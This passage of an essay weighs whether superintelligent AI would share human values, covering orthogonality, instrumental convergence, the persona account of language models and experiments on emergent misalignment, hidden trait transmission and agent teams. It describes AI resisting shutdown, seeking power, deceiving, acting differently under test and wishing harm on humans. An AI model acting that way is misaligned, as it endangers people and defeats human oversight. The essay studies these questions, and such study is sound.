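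Unlike Hortense, a paperclip maximiser need not be in conflict with itself. It could cooperate perfectly with every later version of itself and still treat everyone else as raw material. Coherence would make it ethical only if it regarded other agents as importantly like its own later selves, and it seems able to deny that likeness without contradicting itself. Petersen's point about learning is stronger, since it shows that designers cannot simply install a complex goal. But what a machine ended up valuing would depend on what it had to reason from, just as Darwin's bee would judge some of its bee values by other bee values.

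### Knowing what is right and not caring

Dung defends the orthogonality thesis against two objections. The first is that intelligence and moral thinking develop together. Peter Railton supports this with evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. He suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove moral sensitivity from a highly intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. Railton's hypothesis gives some reason to expect a superintelligence to be moral, though he does not claim that it would have to be.

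Dung replies that, under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is independent of final goals but not of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and always know what it morally ought to do, without caring about doing it. If its only final goal were to make paperclips, changing that goal would normally lead it to make fewer paperclips, so it would have no motive to change the goal even though it could. Dung compares this to a person who wants his football team to win. That desire gives the person a reason to keep it, because without it he might join the other side.

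People do seem to revise their deepest aims, but Dung offers two reasons why a machine might not. Our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. Or humans may differ from AI systems, whose goals often come from a training process independent of their reasoning.

Dung's reply works well against someone who expects a machine with one fixed goal to argue itself out of it, but less well against Railton, whose hypothesis concerns how a mind develops. A machine that acquired its goals while learning about the world might acquire moral ones too. Dung's reply also assumes that nothing can motivate a superintelligence unless it serves a goal the machine already has. People who think moral truths can motivate by themselves reject this assumption.

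The second objection, from the mathematician Olle Häggström, links moral knowledge to motivation through internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements always motivate. If internalism is true, and there are moral truths that a superintelligence could know, then a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what is right. Dung points out that many internalists hold a weaker view, such as that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine might be neither, and its other motives might outweigh its moral ones.

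Dung then grants the strong version and argues that it still doesn't help. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and be completely unmoved by it, but they deny that she is making sincere moral judgements. Likewise, if a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalists will conclude that it never genuinely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

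His reply affects two of the forecaster's estimates. If strong internalism is true, a mind that has found a moral truth will be moved by it, so she should raise her estimate for motivation. But she should lower her estimate for finding, because a mind that merely says the right things no longer counts as having found a moral truth. In the illustration, the estimate for finding might fall from 0.8 to 0.4 while the estimate for motivation rises from 0.5 to 1, which would leave the total at 12 per cent.

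Dung also gives a positive argument based on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to obtain as much reward as it can. Designers can train a system to excel at almost anything they choose to reward, provided that the rewards do not come too rarely. Systems that play video games often find exploits, such as moving in circles forever to collect points, and so end up skillfully pursuing a goal that nobody would call sensible.

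He admits that this may not extend to a superintelligence. Perhaps only some kinds of reward could produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems, and the argument may not apply to systems trained by other methods. He thinks that to undermine the thesis, a critic has to show that a mind cannot have or learn certain abilities without certain goals. Of the arguments considered so far, Railton's comes closest to attempting this.

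### Swinburne's perfectly free God

Danaher mentions that some theists, among them the philosopher Richard Swinburne, hold a similar view about God. Swinburne has argued that omniscience may imply perfect goodness, but his argument depends on God's freedom as well as his knowledge. If there are moral truths, an omniscient being knows which actions are good. Swinburne thinks that anyone who sees that an action is good sees a reason to do it, and so has some inclination to do it. Humans often see what is best and do something else because they are tired, frightened or tempted. In Swinburne's view, God is perfectly free, meaning that only reasons influence his choices, so he always does what he sees to be best.

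Swinburne's argument about God has nearly the same structure as the argument about superintelligence, but it is stronger. God knows every moral truth by definition and has no inclinations that compete with his reasons. A superintelligence knows a great deal, but it has whatever inclinations its makers and its training gave it. A final goal of making paperclips could override its moral beliefs as temptation overrides ours. To apply Swinburne's argument to a machine, a forecaster would have to show that somebody had built one with no arbitrary aims, and it is unclear why such a machine would do anything, including look for moral truths.

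### Why two unrelated goals could lead to the same power station

Even if we cannot infer a machine's final goals from its intelligence, we may be able to predict some of the means it would choose. Bostrom argues in his instrumental convergence thesis that certain things would improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to seek them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources.

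Two superintelligences could have goals with nothing in common. One aims to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible, and the other aims to make the frescoes in a particular chapel last as long as possible. Each has a reason to keep running whenever its goal is more likely to succeed if it keeps running (probability *p*) than if somebody switches it off (probability *q*). For the pi machine, *q* is close to zero because nobody else wants that many decimals. For the fresco machine, *q* is higher because humans also look after frescoes, but *p* is still greater than *q* if the machine is the better conservator.

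The same comparison works for the rest of the list. Each machine will do more for its present goal if it still has that goal next year. Greater intelligence and better technology would help one machine design faster methods of calculation and the other understand how plaster decays. Both could use the local power station, one to run more computers and the other to keep the chapel at the right humidity.

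A machine with a modest goal may still use a great deal of resources. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about one small region of space. It could still use material from far outside that region to build stronger defences and to run computers that look for better ways to use what is inside. A machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking its count, as long as checking did not require it to give up anything else it valued. Such machines could harm humans to stop them from interfering, or to use the matter in their bodies.

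This derivation does not attribute fear, greed or human ambition to the machines. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for this reason. Many people file a tax return to avoid the trouble that follows if they don't, without having any drive to file one. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) adds that nobody has to program these subgoals in, since being disabled would stop a system from making further progress towards almost any objective. The derivation requires an agent that plans for the future and chooses effective means, so it would not apply to every AI system.

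Bostrom allows for many exceptions. Intelligence uses resources, for instance, and a sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after fixing itself to a rock. A machine that arrives late among equally powerful rivals may find no resources left to take. In some circumstances, promoting human welfare might even be the best means to its goal, though Bostrom warns that it would stop as soon as another course served that goal better.

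Critics have found further gaps. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, and that something can serve one of them without serving the whole set. If the fresco machine also wants to obey the museum's director, and the director tells it to switch off, what it does depends on how much weight it gives each goal. The comparison of *p* with *q* also assumes that promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, examines this and other accounts of promotion and doubts that they adequately support Bostrom's argument.

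Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis by asking what rational agents would choose if we selected their desires at random. He finds that they would tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their desires, but his earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, gives most of the other items, including survival and resources, no better than even odds. Random selection may also be the wrong test. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a mathematical argument by Turner and colleagues on the ground that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is little evidence of how it will behave. For example, a vegetarian might well order steak if we shuffled her tastes at random, but this gives us no reason to expect her to order it with the tastes she has.

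These objections weaken the claim that nearly any superintelligence would seek power. They weaken a forecast about a particular machine much less, if we know that it has a long-range goal and can see how we might get in its way. For example, the pi machine would calculate more decimals with the power station than without it.

### Whether a machine would hold on to its goals

Dung's footballer and both machines had a reason to keep their existing goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require agents to keep their goals. The relevant kind of rationality, which they call means-rationality, requires only that agents take suitable means to their current goals. An agent that gives up a goal does not violate this requirement, because it no longer has that goal.

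A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples to argue against it. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, does not press the button, and never finishes the wall. The critic says that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that it depended on the button. On the second day she is not irrational, because she no longer wants the wall to be blue.

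Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that an agent who sets herself up to fail in this way never fails at a goal she still has when the failure occurs. The critic answers that means-rationality concerns taking the necessary means, whether or not one fails, and pressing the button was a necessary means. The critic seems right about Marian as most people would imagine her. Southan agrees in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it and can be rational, and he denies only that giving it up must be irrational.

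Another commenter makes the disagreement clearer by separating two kinds of agent. Let s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on be the states of the world at later times, V<sub>0</sub> the agent's present values, and V<sub>1</sub>, V<sub>2</sub> and so on the values it will have at those times. The agent could try to maximise either of these totals:

- V<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>) + V<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>2</sub>) + …
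- V<sub>1</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>) + V<sub>2</sub>(s<sub>2</sub>) + …

An agent that maximises the upper total judges the whole future by what it values now, so it will normally protect those values. An agent that maximises the lower total would, if it could, switch at once to a goal so easy that it was always satisfied. The commenter expects developers to build the first kind, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that are not. Southan finds this plausible but notes that it relies on assumptions about particular machines, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about almost any intelligent agent.

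Even if the timing objection succeeds, it gives little reason to expect greater intelligence to bring moral motives. It does not answer the arguments about resources, and a machine that could rationally abandon a bad goal could just as rationally abandon a good one.

An intelligent agent can also have a reason to adopt something like a moral motive. Bostrom's example is an agent that misses out on good deals because possible partners don't trust it. It might make honouring its commitments a final goal and let the others verify that it had done so. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) mentions the related problem that others may treat an agent worse because they know it is rational. In such cases an intelligent machine would have a reason to become trustworthy, but only towards partners whose trust it needs and who can inspect its goals, and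 humans might not remain in that position for long.

### What a sentient superintelligence might think of us

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, begins by asking readers to imagine that alien ships will reach Earth in 2040 after intercepting all our broadcasts. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He asks how such visitors would judge us, and then how a sentient superintelligence would. He proposes eight principles that it might hold and gives each a level of confidence, which he describes as subjective and tentative. Most of them could help us only if something else were also true:

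| Possible principle | Van Belle's confidence | What else would have to be true for it to help us |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat lesser beings as you hope greater ones will treat you | High | The machine expects a greater successor that will follow its example |
| More sentient beings have stronger compassion and fairness | Low | The machine's power does not corrupt it |
| More sentient beings draw finer moral distinctions | High | It uses them in our favour |
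| Moral views vary more among superintelligences than among humans | High | The kinder ones prevail |
| Preserve other species in case they have something irreplaceable | High | We have something that the machine cannot copy |
| Protect beings that may be sentient | High | It gives this more weight than its own needs |
| Favour one's makers and relatives | Low | It regards us as family |
| Give less to beings of lower sentience | High | None, since this one works against us |

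Van Belle assumes that a sentient superintelligence will hold moral beliefs and act on them, though not that more intelligent beings are more moral. He therefore takes for granted the premise about motivation on which the argument from intelligence most obviously depends. He cites Dung here, although Dung denies that moral understanding is enough to make a superintelligence act morally. Van Belle does not need moral realism, because a machine could hold these principles even if there were no moral truths. He mainly tries to work out how a moral superintelligence would treat us, which corresponds to the last of the four premises. If he persuaded the forecaster to raise her probability for that premise from 50 to 90 per cent, her overall estimate would rise only from 12 to about 22 per cent.

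The principle of treating lesser beings as one hopes to be treated by greater ones is the most promising, because it could appeal to a machine that cared only about itself. A superintelligence that expected a still greater one to replace it might spare us in the hope of setting a precedent. However, it could protect itself more directly by designing its successor to be loyal, or by not building one. Humans who expect superintelligence within their lifetimes have the same reason to set a good example, but this has so far done little to improve the treatment of chickens.

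Van Belle also draws up a scorecard that a superintelligence might use to rate humanity's help in creating it. We get our highest mark for financial investment, and poor marks for the quality of our data and the purposes of our AI systems. This record could count in our favour only if the machine valued its own existence and was grateful for it. Gratitude is one of the feelings that Hume's Demea thought too tied to the human situation to attribute to God. Van Belle himself notes that many religions made their gods in the image of mankind, and asks whether we are doing the same with machines.

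## Testing the argument that AI trained on human writing will have human motives

Van Belle asks whether we are making machines in our own image. In one respect engineers now do this on purpose, by training language models on an enormous amount of human writing. The resulting systems can discuss mercy and cruelty in much the same words as we do. A hopeful forecaster can therefore argue, without appealing to ancestry or intelligence, that a superintelligence will care about people because it will have learned what to care about from people.

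The argument from training on human writing is better than the one from gifted children, because it describes a process that could put human motives into a machine with no human brain. But training might teach the machine to reproduce what people write without giving it their motives. If it does give the machine motives, they could be any that people write about.

### A tiny dot in a large space

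Before language models, people who worried about AI often started from the idea, which Yudkowsky did much to popularise, of a space containing every possible design for a mind. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* describes all the humans who have ever lived as one tiny dot in this space, since we all share the same brain structures, such as the cortex and cerebellum. "Artificial intelligence" covers everything outside the dot, and Yudkowsky thought that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. What an AI wants may therefore depend on its design, and someone who asks what AIs in general want is treating them as a single tribe with peculiar customs.

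The picture is a good reason to distrust any claim about what all AIs will be like, including the claim that they will all be callous. But like the orthogonality thesis, it doesn't show which minds people are likely to build. Almost every possible string of a million letters is gibberish, yet almost every book in a library makes sense, because authors don't choose letters at random. Engineers don't choose minds at random either, and training on human writing looks like a way of aiming at the dot. How close they get depends on what a model learns from the writing.

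### How a model learns to play a character

Engineers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they adjust the model until it is good at predicting how a text continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a model at this stage that was given the opening of a story. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but doesn't know that David wants the job himself. The model continued with David giving her a lukewarm reference. To write that, it needed some representation of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know. After training on enough text, a model can portray many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films.

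In the second stage, post-training, engineers give the model dialogues between a user and a character they call the Assistant, and reinforce the replies they like. On the persona account, this mostly selects and refines a character the model can already produce, so people who talk to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, are talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think it is risky to attribute goals and beliefs to the model but sensible to attribute them to the character, just as we attribute ambition to David.

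Some odd behaviour fits this account well. When someone asked why humans crave sugar, one Claude model wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a remark about its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. More probably, the model had learned from stories about the paperclip maximiser and gave its character the sort of secret goal that AIs have in such stories.

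Researchers have also found that some patterns of activity inside models respond to sarcastic or secretive people in the training text. When researchers strengthen these patterns, the Assistant becomes sarcastic or secretive too, so the model seems to represent the Assistant using the same mechanisms it uses for other characters. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be skewed, because patterns left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than patterns the model learned later.

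One of their own experiments fits poorly with the simplest version of the account. They wrote a passage in the user's voice, in which the user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant must solve a puzzle about dice, and if tails, it must work out how to poison a city's water supply. When asked to continue the passage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The bias persisted across many variants, whereas the pre-trained model it came from was usually close to even. On the simplest account, the Assistant's preferences should not have affected the result, because the Assistant was not speaking. Either the character's preferences affect everything the model writes, or something besides the character has acquired similar ones.

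If the persona account is largely right, a forecaster has a real reason to expect human-like motives as well as human-like beliefs, since the character's aims would drive what the system does. But David's motives are human too. Human writing includes the memoirs of torturers as well as those of nurses, and a model that can produce both has no built-in tendency toward the nurse's motives. The account supports a hopeful forecast only if post-training selects a decent character and keeps it in place.

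Training AI on human writing also gives forecasts some influence over the outcome. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and others found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. A forecaster who publishes a story about a treacherous AI may therefore make the forecast slightly more likely to come true.

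### What might be behind the character

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence built by current methods to have motives very unlike ours, even if it sounds human. Their argument doesn't assume that machines are cold. In an online supplement, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they reject the forecast that AIs will take revenge for unpaid labour. That forecast would help their case, but they say nobody has shown that an AI would have the feelings behind human vengefulness. They also reject the forecast that a superintelligence would destroy us by misunderstanding its instructions, because they think it would know what we wanted but not care.

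Their best example of human-like behaviour with an inhuman cause is a chess move. In 1996 the world champion Garry Kasparov played an early version of Deep Blue, which gave up a pawn for a subtle advantage. Kasparov called the sacrifice "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had found it by searching through a vast number of positions. It had no love of chess and didn't want to win in the way Kasparov did.

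The comparison with language models is imperfect, because nobody trained Deep Blue to predict what Kasparov would do. Representing people's motives can help a system that learns by predicting people, but a chess program has no such use for them. Even so, a system can represent a motive without having it, just as a detective can predict a poisoner's next step without wanting to poison anyone.

Marks and colleagues describe several views of whether a model has aims beyond those of the Assistant character. At one extreme, the model is an alien actor wearing the Assistant as a mask, which it might one day take off. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. In between, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch between characters until it found one the user liked. The system as a whole would then behave as if it aimed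 to hold the user's attention, though no character had that aim, so a forecaster who had studied each character carefully would miss it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, sets out the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares in steps:

1. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training.
2. What an AI with such drives wants most is a world that is worth almost nothing by human standards.
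3. A superintelligence with such drives could take over the world and get what it wants most.

Carlsmith isn't sure about the first step. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. But a language model has concepts such as honesty and harmlessness before post-training begins, so training can make it care about them directly. It may know what honesty is without caring about it, but having the concept early makes caring more likely. Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count each episode of bizarre conduct as evidence that AI is hard to make safe, but don't count the many uneventful conversations as evidence that it is easier than they thought. That complaint seems fair. He adds that when AIs have deceived people or resisted shutdown in experiments, they have mostly done so for reasons we can recognise,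 such as finishing a task, and rarely for a goal that no human would have.

Even so, he thinks it quite plausible that current systems would prove to have very strange motives if we really understood them. (He wrote the essay shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, but was speaking for himself.) His main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that a safe AI doesn't need human motives. An image classifier can sort photographs reliably even though it makes some mistakes that no person would make. In the same way, an AI that follows instructions and refuses every opportunity to seize power would be safe, even if its reasons for refusing were peculiar. An AI would need perfect motives only if we let it reshape the whole future according to its own goals.

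This separates two forecasts that people often confuse: that a machine will treat us acceptably, and that it will share our morality. Someone can make the first without the second, much as Harris predicts that posthumans will show restraint merely out of fear. But Carlsmith admits that strange motives make the first forecast harder, because we can't work out what a system will do in a new situation by asking what a decent person would do.

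### Ten American lives

If the persona account is right, models should have something like values, and these should resemble human ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then made each model choose between two outcomes at a time, presenting each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

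To see whether the choices hung together, they fitted a formula to them:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here μ is the average value that a model seems to place on an outcome, σ measures how much that value varies between occasions, and Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns the result into a probability. For example, if the average values of two outcomes differ by one unit and each σ is 0.7, the model should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time. A model that chose at random, or preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, would not fit the formula.

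A utility function, which assigns each option a value, fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of options were cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60 per cent of the time.

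Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. But a paperclip maximiser would also choose consistently, so the models' consistency isn't evidence that they share human values or human failings. To test whether they do, we have to look at what they chose.

In the most alarming result, the researchers calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model seems to have included everyone in its moral circle, but to have given them very unequal weight.

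The ratio of ten to one depends on how they calculated it. They assumed that the value of saving N people from a country is

U(N) = a ln N + b

where a measures how much the number of people matters and b how much the model favours that country. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much value as going from 1 to 10. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their citizens is e<sup>(difference in b) ÷ a</sup>. A tenfold rate therefore requires a difference in b of about 2.3 times a. If a is small, because the model pays little attention to how many people are involved, even a slight preference for one country produces an enormous exchange rate. The figure may owe as much to insensitivity to numbers as to a low regard for Americans.

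Both would be recognisable human failings. People care more about some nationalities than others, and most of us don't feel ten times worse about ten times as many deaths. The particular ranking is less familiar, since few human groups would put Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and both above American ones. More hopefully, larger models tended to be more averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, although a few capable models were exceptions. Many people would share that aversion, so this is some evidence of shared values. Larger models were also more opposed to outcomes in which their own values had changed. That could be a human trait, an instance of instrumental convergence, or neither.

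These results cover only what models chose when asked. Someone who ticks "world peace" on a questionnaire may do nothing for it, and the study has little about action that required giving something up. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The study's findings are much stronger evidence that such models had something like moral priorities than that those priorities would govern what a powerful system does.

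### Bad code and worse company

In an experiment reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security holes without warning the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and some expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment.

The persona account explains the broad malice as the result of an inference about what sort of character would write such code. To use invented numbers, suppose a model starts out treating the Assistant as 99 times more likely to be a careful helper than a saboteur, and that a careful helper leaves an unexplained security hole in 1 per cent of programs and a saboteur in 50 per cent. After one bad program, the odds in favour of the helper fall to about 2 to 1. After a second, they are about 25 to 1 in favour of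 the saboteur, and a saboteur may well have other unpleasant opinions. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that training works exactly like this. But the same reasoning also explains why models trained on the same code don't become broadly malicious when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. A careful helper and a saboteur would both comply with that request, so complying is no evidence about which one the Assistant is.

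In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer open models, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3.1, but they dispute this explanation. They collected 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Before any harmful training, they measured how far a model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the harmful training examples. After the training, another model scored how evil the answers were, from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training examples tended to get more evil answers. The correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 before the training.

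Li and colleagues reason that if training had turned the Assistant into a villain, it should be villainous about everything. They compared the trained models with ordinary models told to act evil, which showed almost no such pattern on average (−0.08). But the results varied a lot. For Olmo 3.1, the correlation was about −0.65 after harmful training and −0.66 after an instruction to be evil, so the two methods gave nearly the same result for that model. Human villains are also selective. A crooked accountant may be honest with his children, and a character that the model learned from crooked accountants might be too.

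Another result is harder to explain if bad training data gives a model a single evil character. Li and colleagues trained Olmo 3.1 on bad medical advice, after which 4.5 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Removing a direction in its internal activity that they had associated with its bad conduct lowered the rate to 1.3 per cent. When they instead removed, from the medical-advice model, the direction they had found in a copy trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3 per cent. If both copies had adopted the same persona, removing this direction should also have lowered the rate.

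Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In an experiment described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt blocked a persona direction while training a model by a method that changes relatively little of it. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, while blocking a random direction left it at 4.4 per cent. But when they trained the entire model and steered it away from the persona, misalignment rose from about 24 to about 51 per cent. The paper also cites a study by Rao and colleagues, who think the evidence for emergent misalignment, and for ways of repairing it, is less robust than earlier reports suggested.

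Bad character can spread between language models through data that looks harmless, which doesn't happen between people. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on Betley's insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They threw out any sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666 or 187, the section of California's penal code for murder. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned.

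These experiments support the idea of shared failings, because the misbehaving models say the sort of things human villains say. They also suggest that a model's statements can be much more human than the process that led to them, since a programmer who spends a month writing sloppy code does not usually start wanting to rule the world. A forecaster who relies on an AI's good character therefore has to ask how stable that character is, rather than assume it is as stable as a person's would be.

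### Nine agents and nobody in charge

Most experiments test one model at a time, but a superintelligence might consist of many copies working together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, using five Claude models. In each team, a manager agent divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each of the other agents, which could not message one another.

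In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The researchers chose the numbers so that no program could meet both goals, and the agents had to choose between spending more money and letting more patients die. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27. That costs $108,000, or $1,080 per patient, even before adding the cost of sending the other 73 home.

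Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

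Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but the difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers took these behaviours into account. The model reading the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which might have influenced its judgements, though it had to quote evidence for each one. The same explanation worked much less well on the news task.

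Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the whole team a written safety specification usually helped, but having agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

This looks like the clearest case of a shared failing, since a safety engineer would recognise the problem and the remedy from human organisations. But the agents may not have failed for human reasons. Each was told to write one part of a program, and developers train models to stay within their instructions. A team of entirely unhuman agents with the same division of labour might also have let patients die because checking was nobody's job. The result is evidence that the agents acted as humans do, but only weak evidence that they had similar motives.

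Either way, the result matters for hopeful forecasts. Facal expects a cooperative civilisation to be kind, and many people expect a society of kind machines to act kindly. In these experiments the agents were all cooperative, but they behaved worse together than the same models did when working alone.

### Minds far beyond these

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes good behaviour in any of these experiments weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

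Evidence about today's models is still quite useful for predicting the next few generations of AI, provided that engineers keep building AI in roughly the same way. Marks and colleagues say that post-training grew substantially in 2025 without making the persona account noticeably worse at predicting what assistants do. They base this on impression rather than measurement, but they work with the models every day.

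They also give reasons why the account may fail later. Programs that started with no human examples have learned by trial and error to play chess and Go better than any person. Any aims these programs have did not come from characters in human writing. If developers come to rely mostly on this kind of training, a system might begin with human characters and develop habits that none of them have. The same could happen to an AI that runs hundreds of factories or works directly with genetic data, because few characters in human writing do anything similar.

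Superintelligence raises a version of this problem even if the persona account stays true. Under that account, we predict what a model will do by asking what its character would do in the same situation. But nobody has ever been able to copy themselves a million times, or had as great an advantage over everyone else as a superintelligence might have over us. The closest examples in human writing are absolute rulers, gods and fictional machines, and few of them are reassuring. A decent character might stay decent with that much power, but its training would have included very little evidence about how decent people do so.

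Extrapolating from the existing results doesn't help much either. Mazeika and colleagues plotted their trends against scores on an exam called MMLU, which has a maximum score of 100 per cent. The trend for more capable models to have preferences against coercive power therefore stops well short of superintelligence. In the experiments on teams, greater capability went with the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so there is no consistent trend to extrapolate.

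Later models will also be trained on a great deal of text about earlier ones. What they learn about how an AI behaves may come increasingly from records of actual assistants, good and bad, rather than from stories about robots. This might preserve a decent character through many generations, or it might slowly replace the human examples on which that character was based with something new. Carlsmith hopes that current methods will remain good enough for AIs of intermediate ability, which could then help to make their successors safe. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on machines cleverer than us, with strange motives, to turn down chances to seize power.

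How much of this applies to posthumans depends on where they come from. If they descend from AIs trained on human text, these experiments are early evidence about their ancestors, but that evidence becomes less relevant to the posthumans with each redesign. The experiments provide almost no evidence about simulators in another world who never read human writing.

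## Deciding when failing to see a reason shows that there is none

A forecaster who has good evidence that posthumans would share our values still has to work out what they would do. Posthumans might have reasons we can't see for doing something that looks monstrous to us, such as simulating the Black Death. Many forecasters try to think of a good enough justification for such a simulation, fail, and quickly conclude that posthumans would have none either. Philosophers of religion have argued about this kind of inference for more than forty years, because a famous modern argument against God's existence depends on it.

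### Five days in a burnt forest

The logical problem of evil is the argument that God and evil cannot both exist. Alston (1991) wrote in *The Inductive Argument from Evil and the Human Cognitive Condition* that almost everyone had come to regard this argument as bankrupt. The evidential problem of evil is the weaker argument that the evil we see makes God's existence unlikely.

The philosopher William Rowe published his evidential argument in 1979. Lightning starts a forest fire that burns a fawn horribly, and the fawn lies in agony for five days before it dies. Nobody's misuse of free will explains this, and an all-powerful God could easily have prevented it. Rowe calls an evil pointless if God could have prevented it without losing an outweighing good or having to permit something equally bad or worse. Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, restates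 the argument roughly as follows:

1. We can see no good that would justify God in permitting the fawn's suffering.
2. So there is probably no such good, and the suffering is probably pointless.
3. If God exists, there are no pointless evils.
4. So God probably does not exist.

The important step is from seeing no reason for a fawn's suffering to concluding that there is probably none. Even the greatest good Rowe can think of, eternal life in God's presence, does not seem to require that the fawn burn. He also asks why God would have needed five days of agony rather than four or one. He doesn't claim to have proved anything, and he thinks someone with stronger independent reasons to believe in God could justifiably conclude that some unknown good explains the suffering.

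### Looking for dogs and looking for fleas

In his 1984 reply to Rowe on the problem of evil, Stephen Wykstra proposed the Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access, or CORNEA. Under this condition, a person may claim on the basis of her situation that something appears to be so only if she can reasonably believe that, had it not been so, her situation would probably have differed in some way she could notice. What she could notice depends on her faculties and the use she has made of them.

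Wykstra gives the example of looking into his garage. If he sees no dog, he can conclude that there is none, but he can't conclude the same about fleas, because he would probably see none even if the garage were full of them. He later called Rowe's step a "noseeum" inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* traces the name to bugs in the American Midwest so small that campers never seem to find them in their tents.

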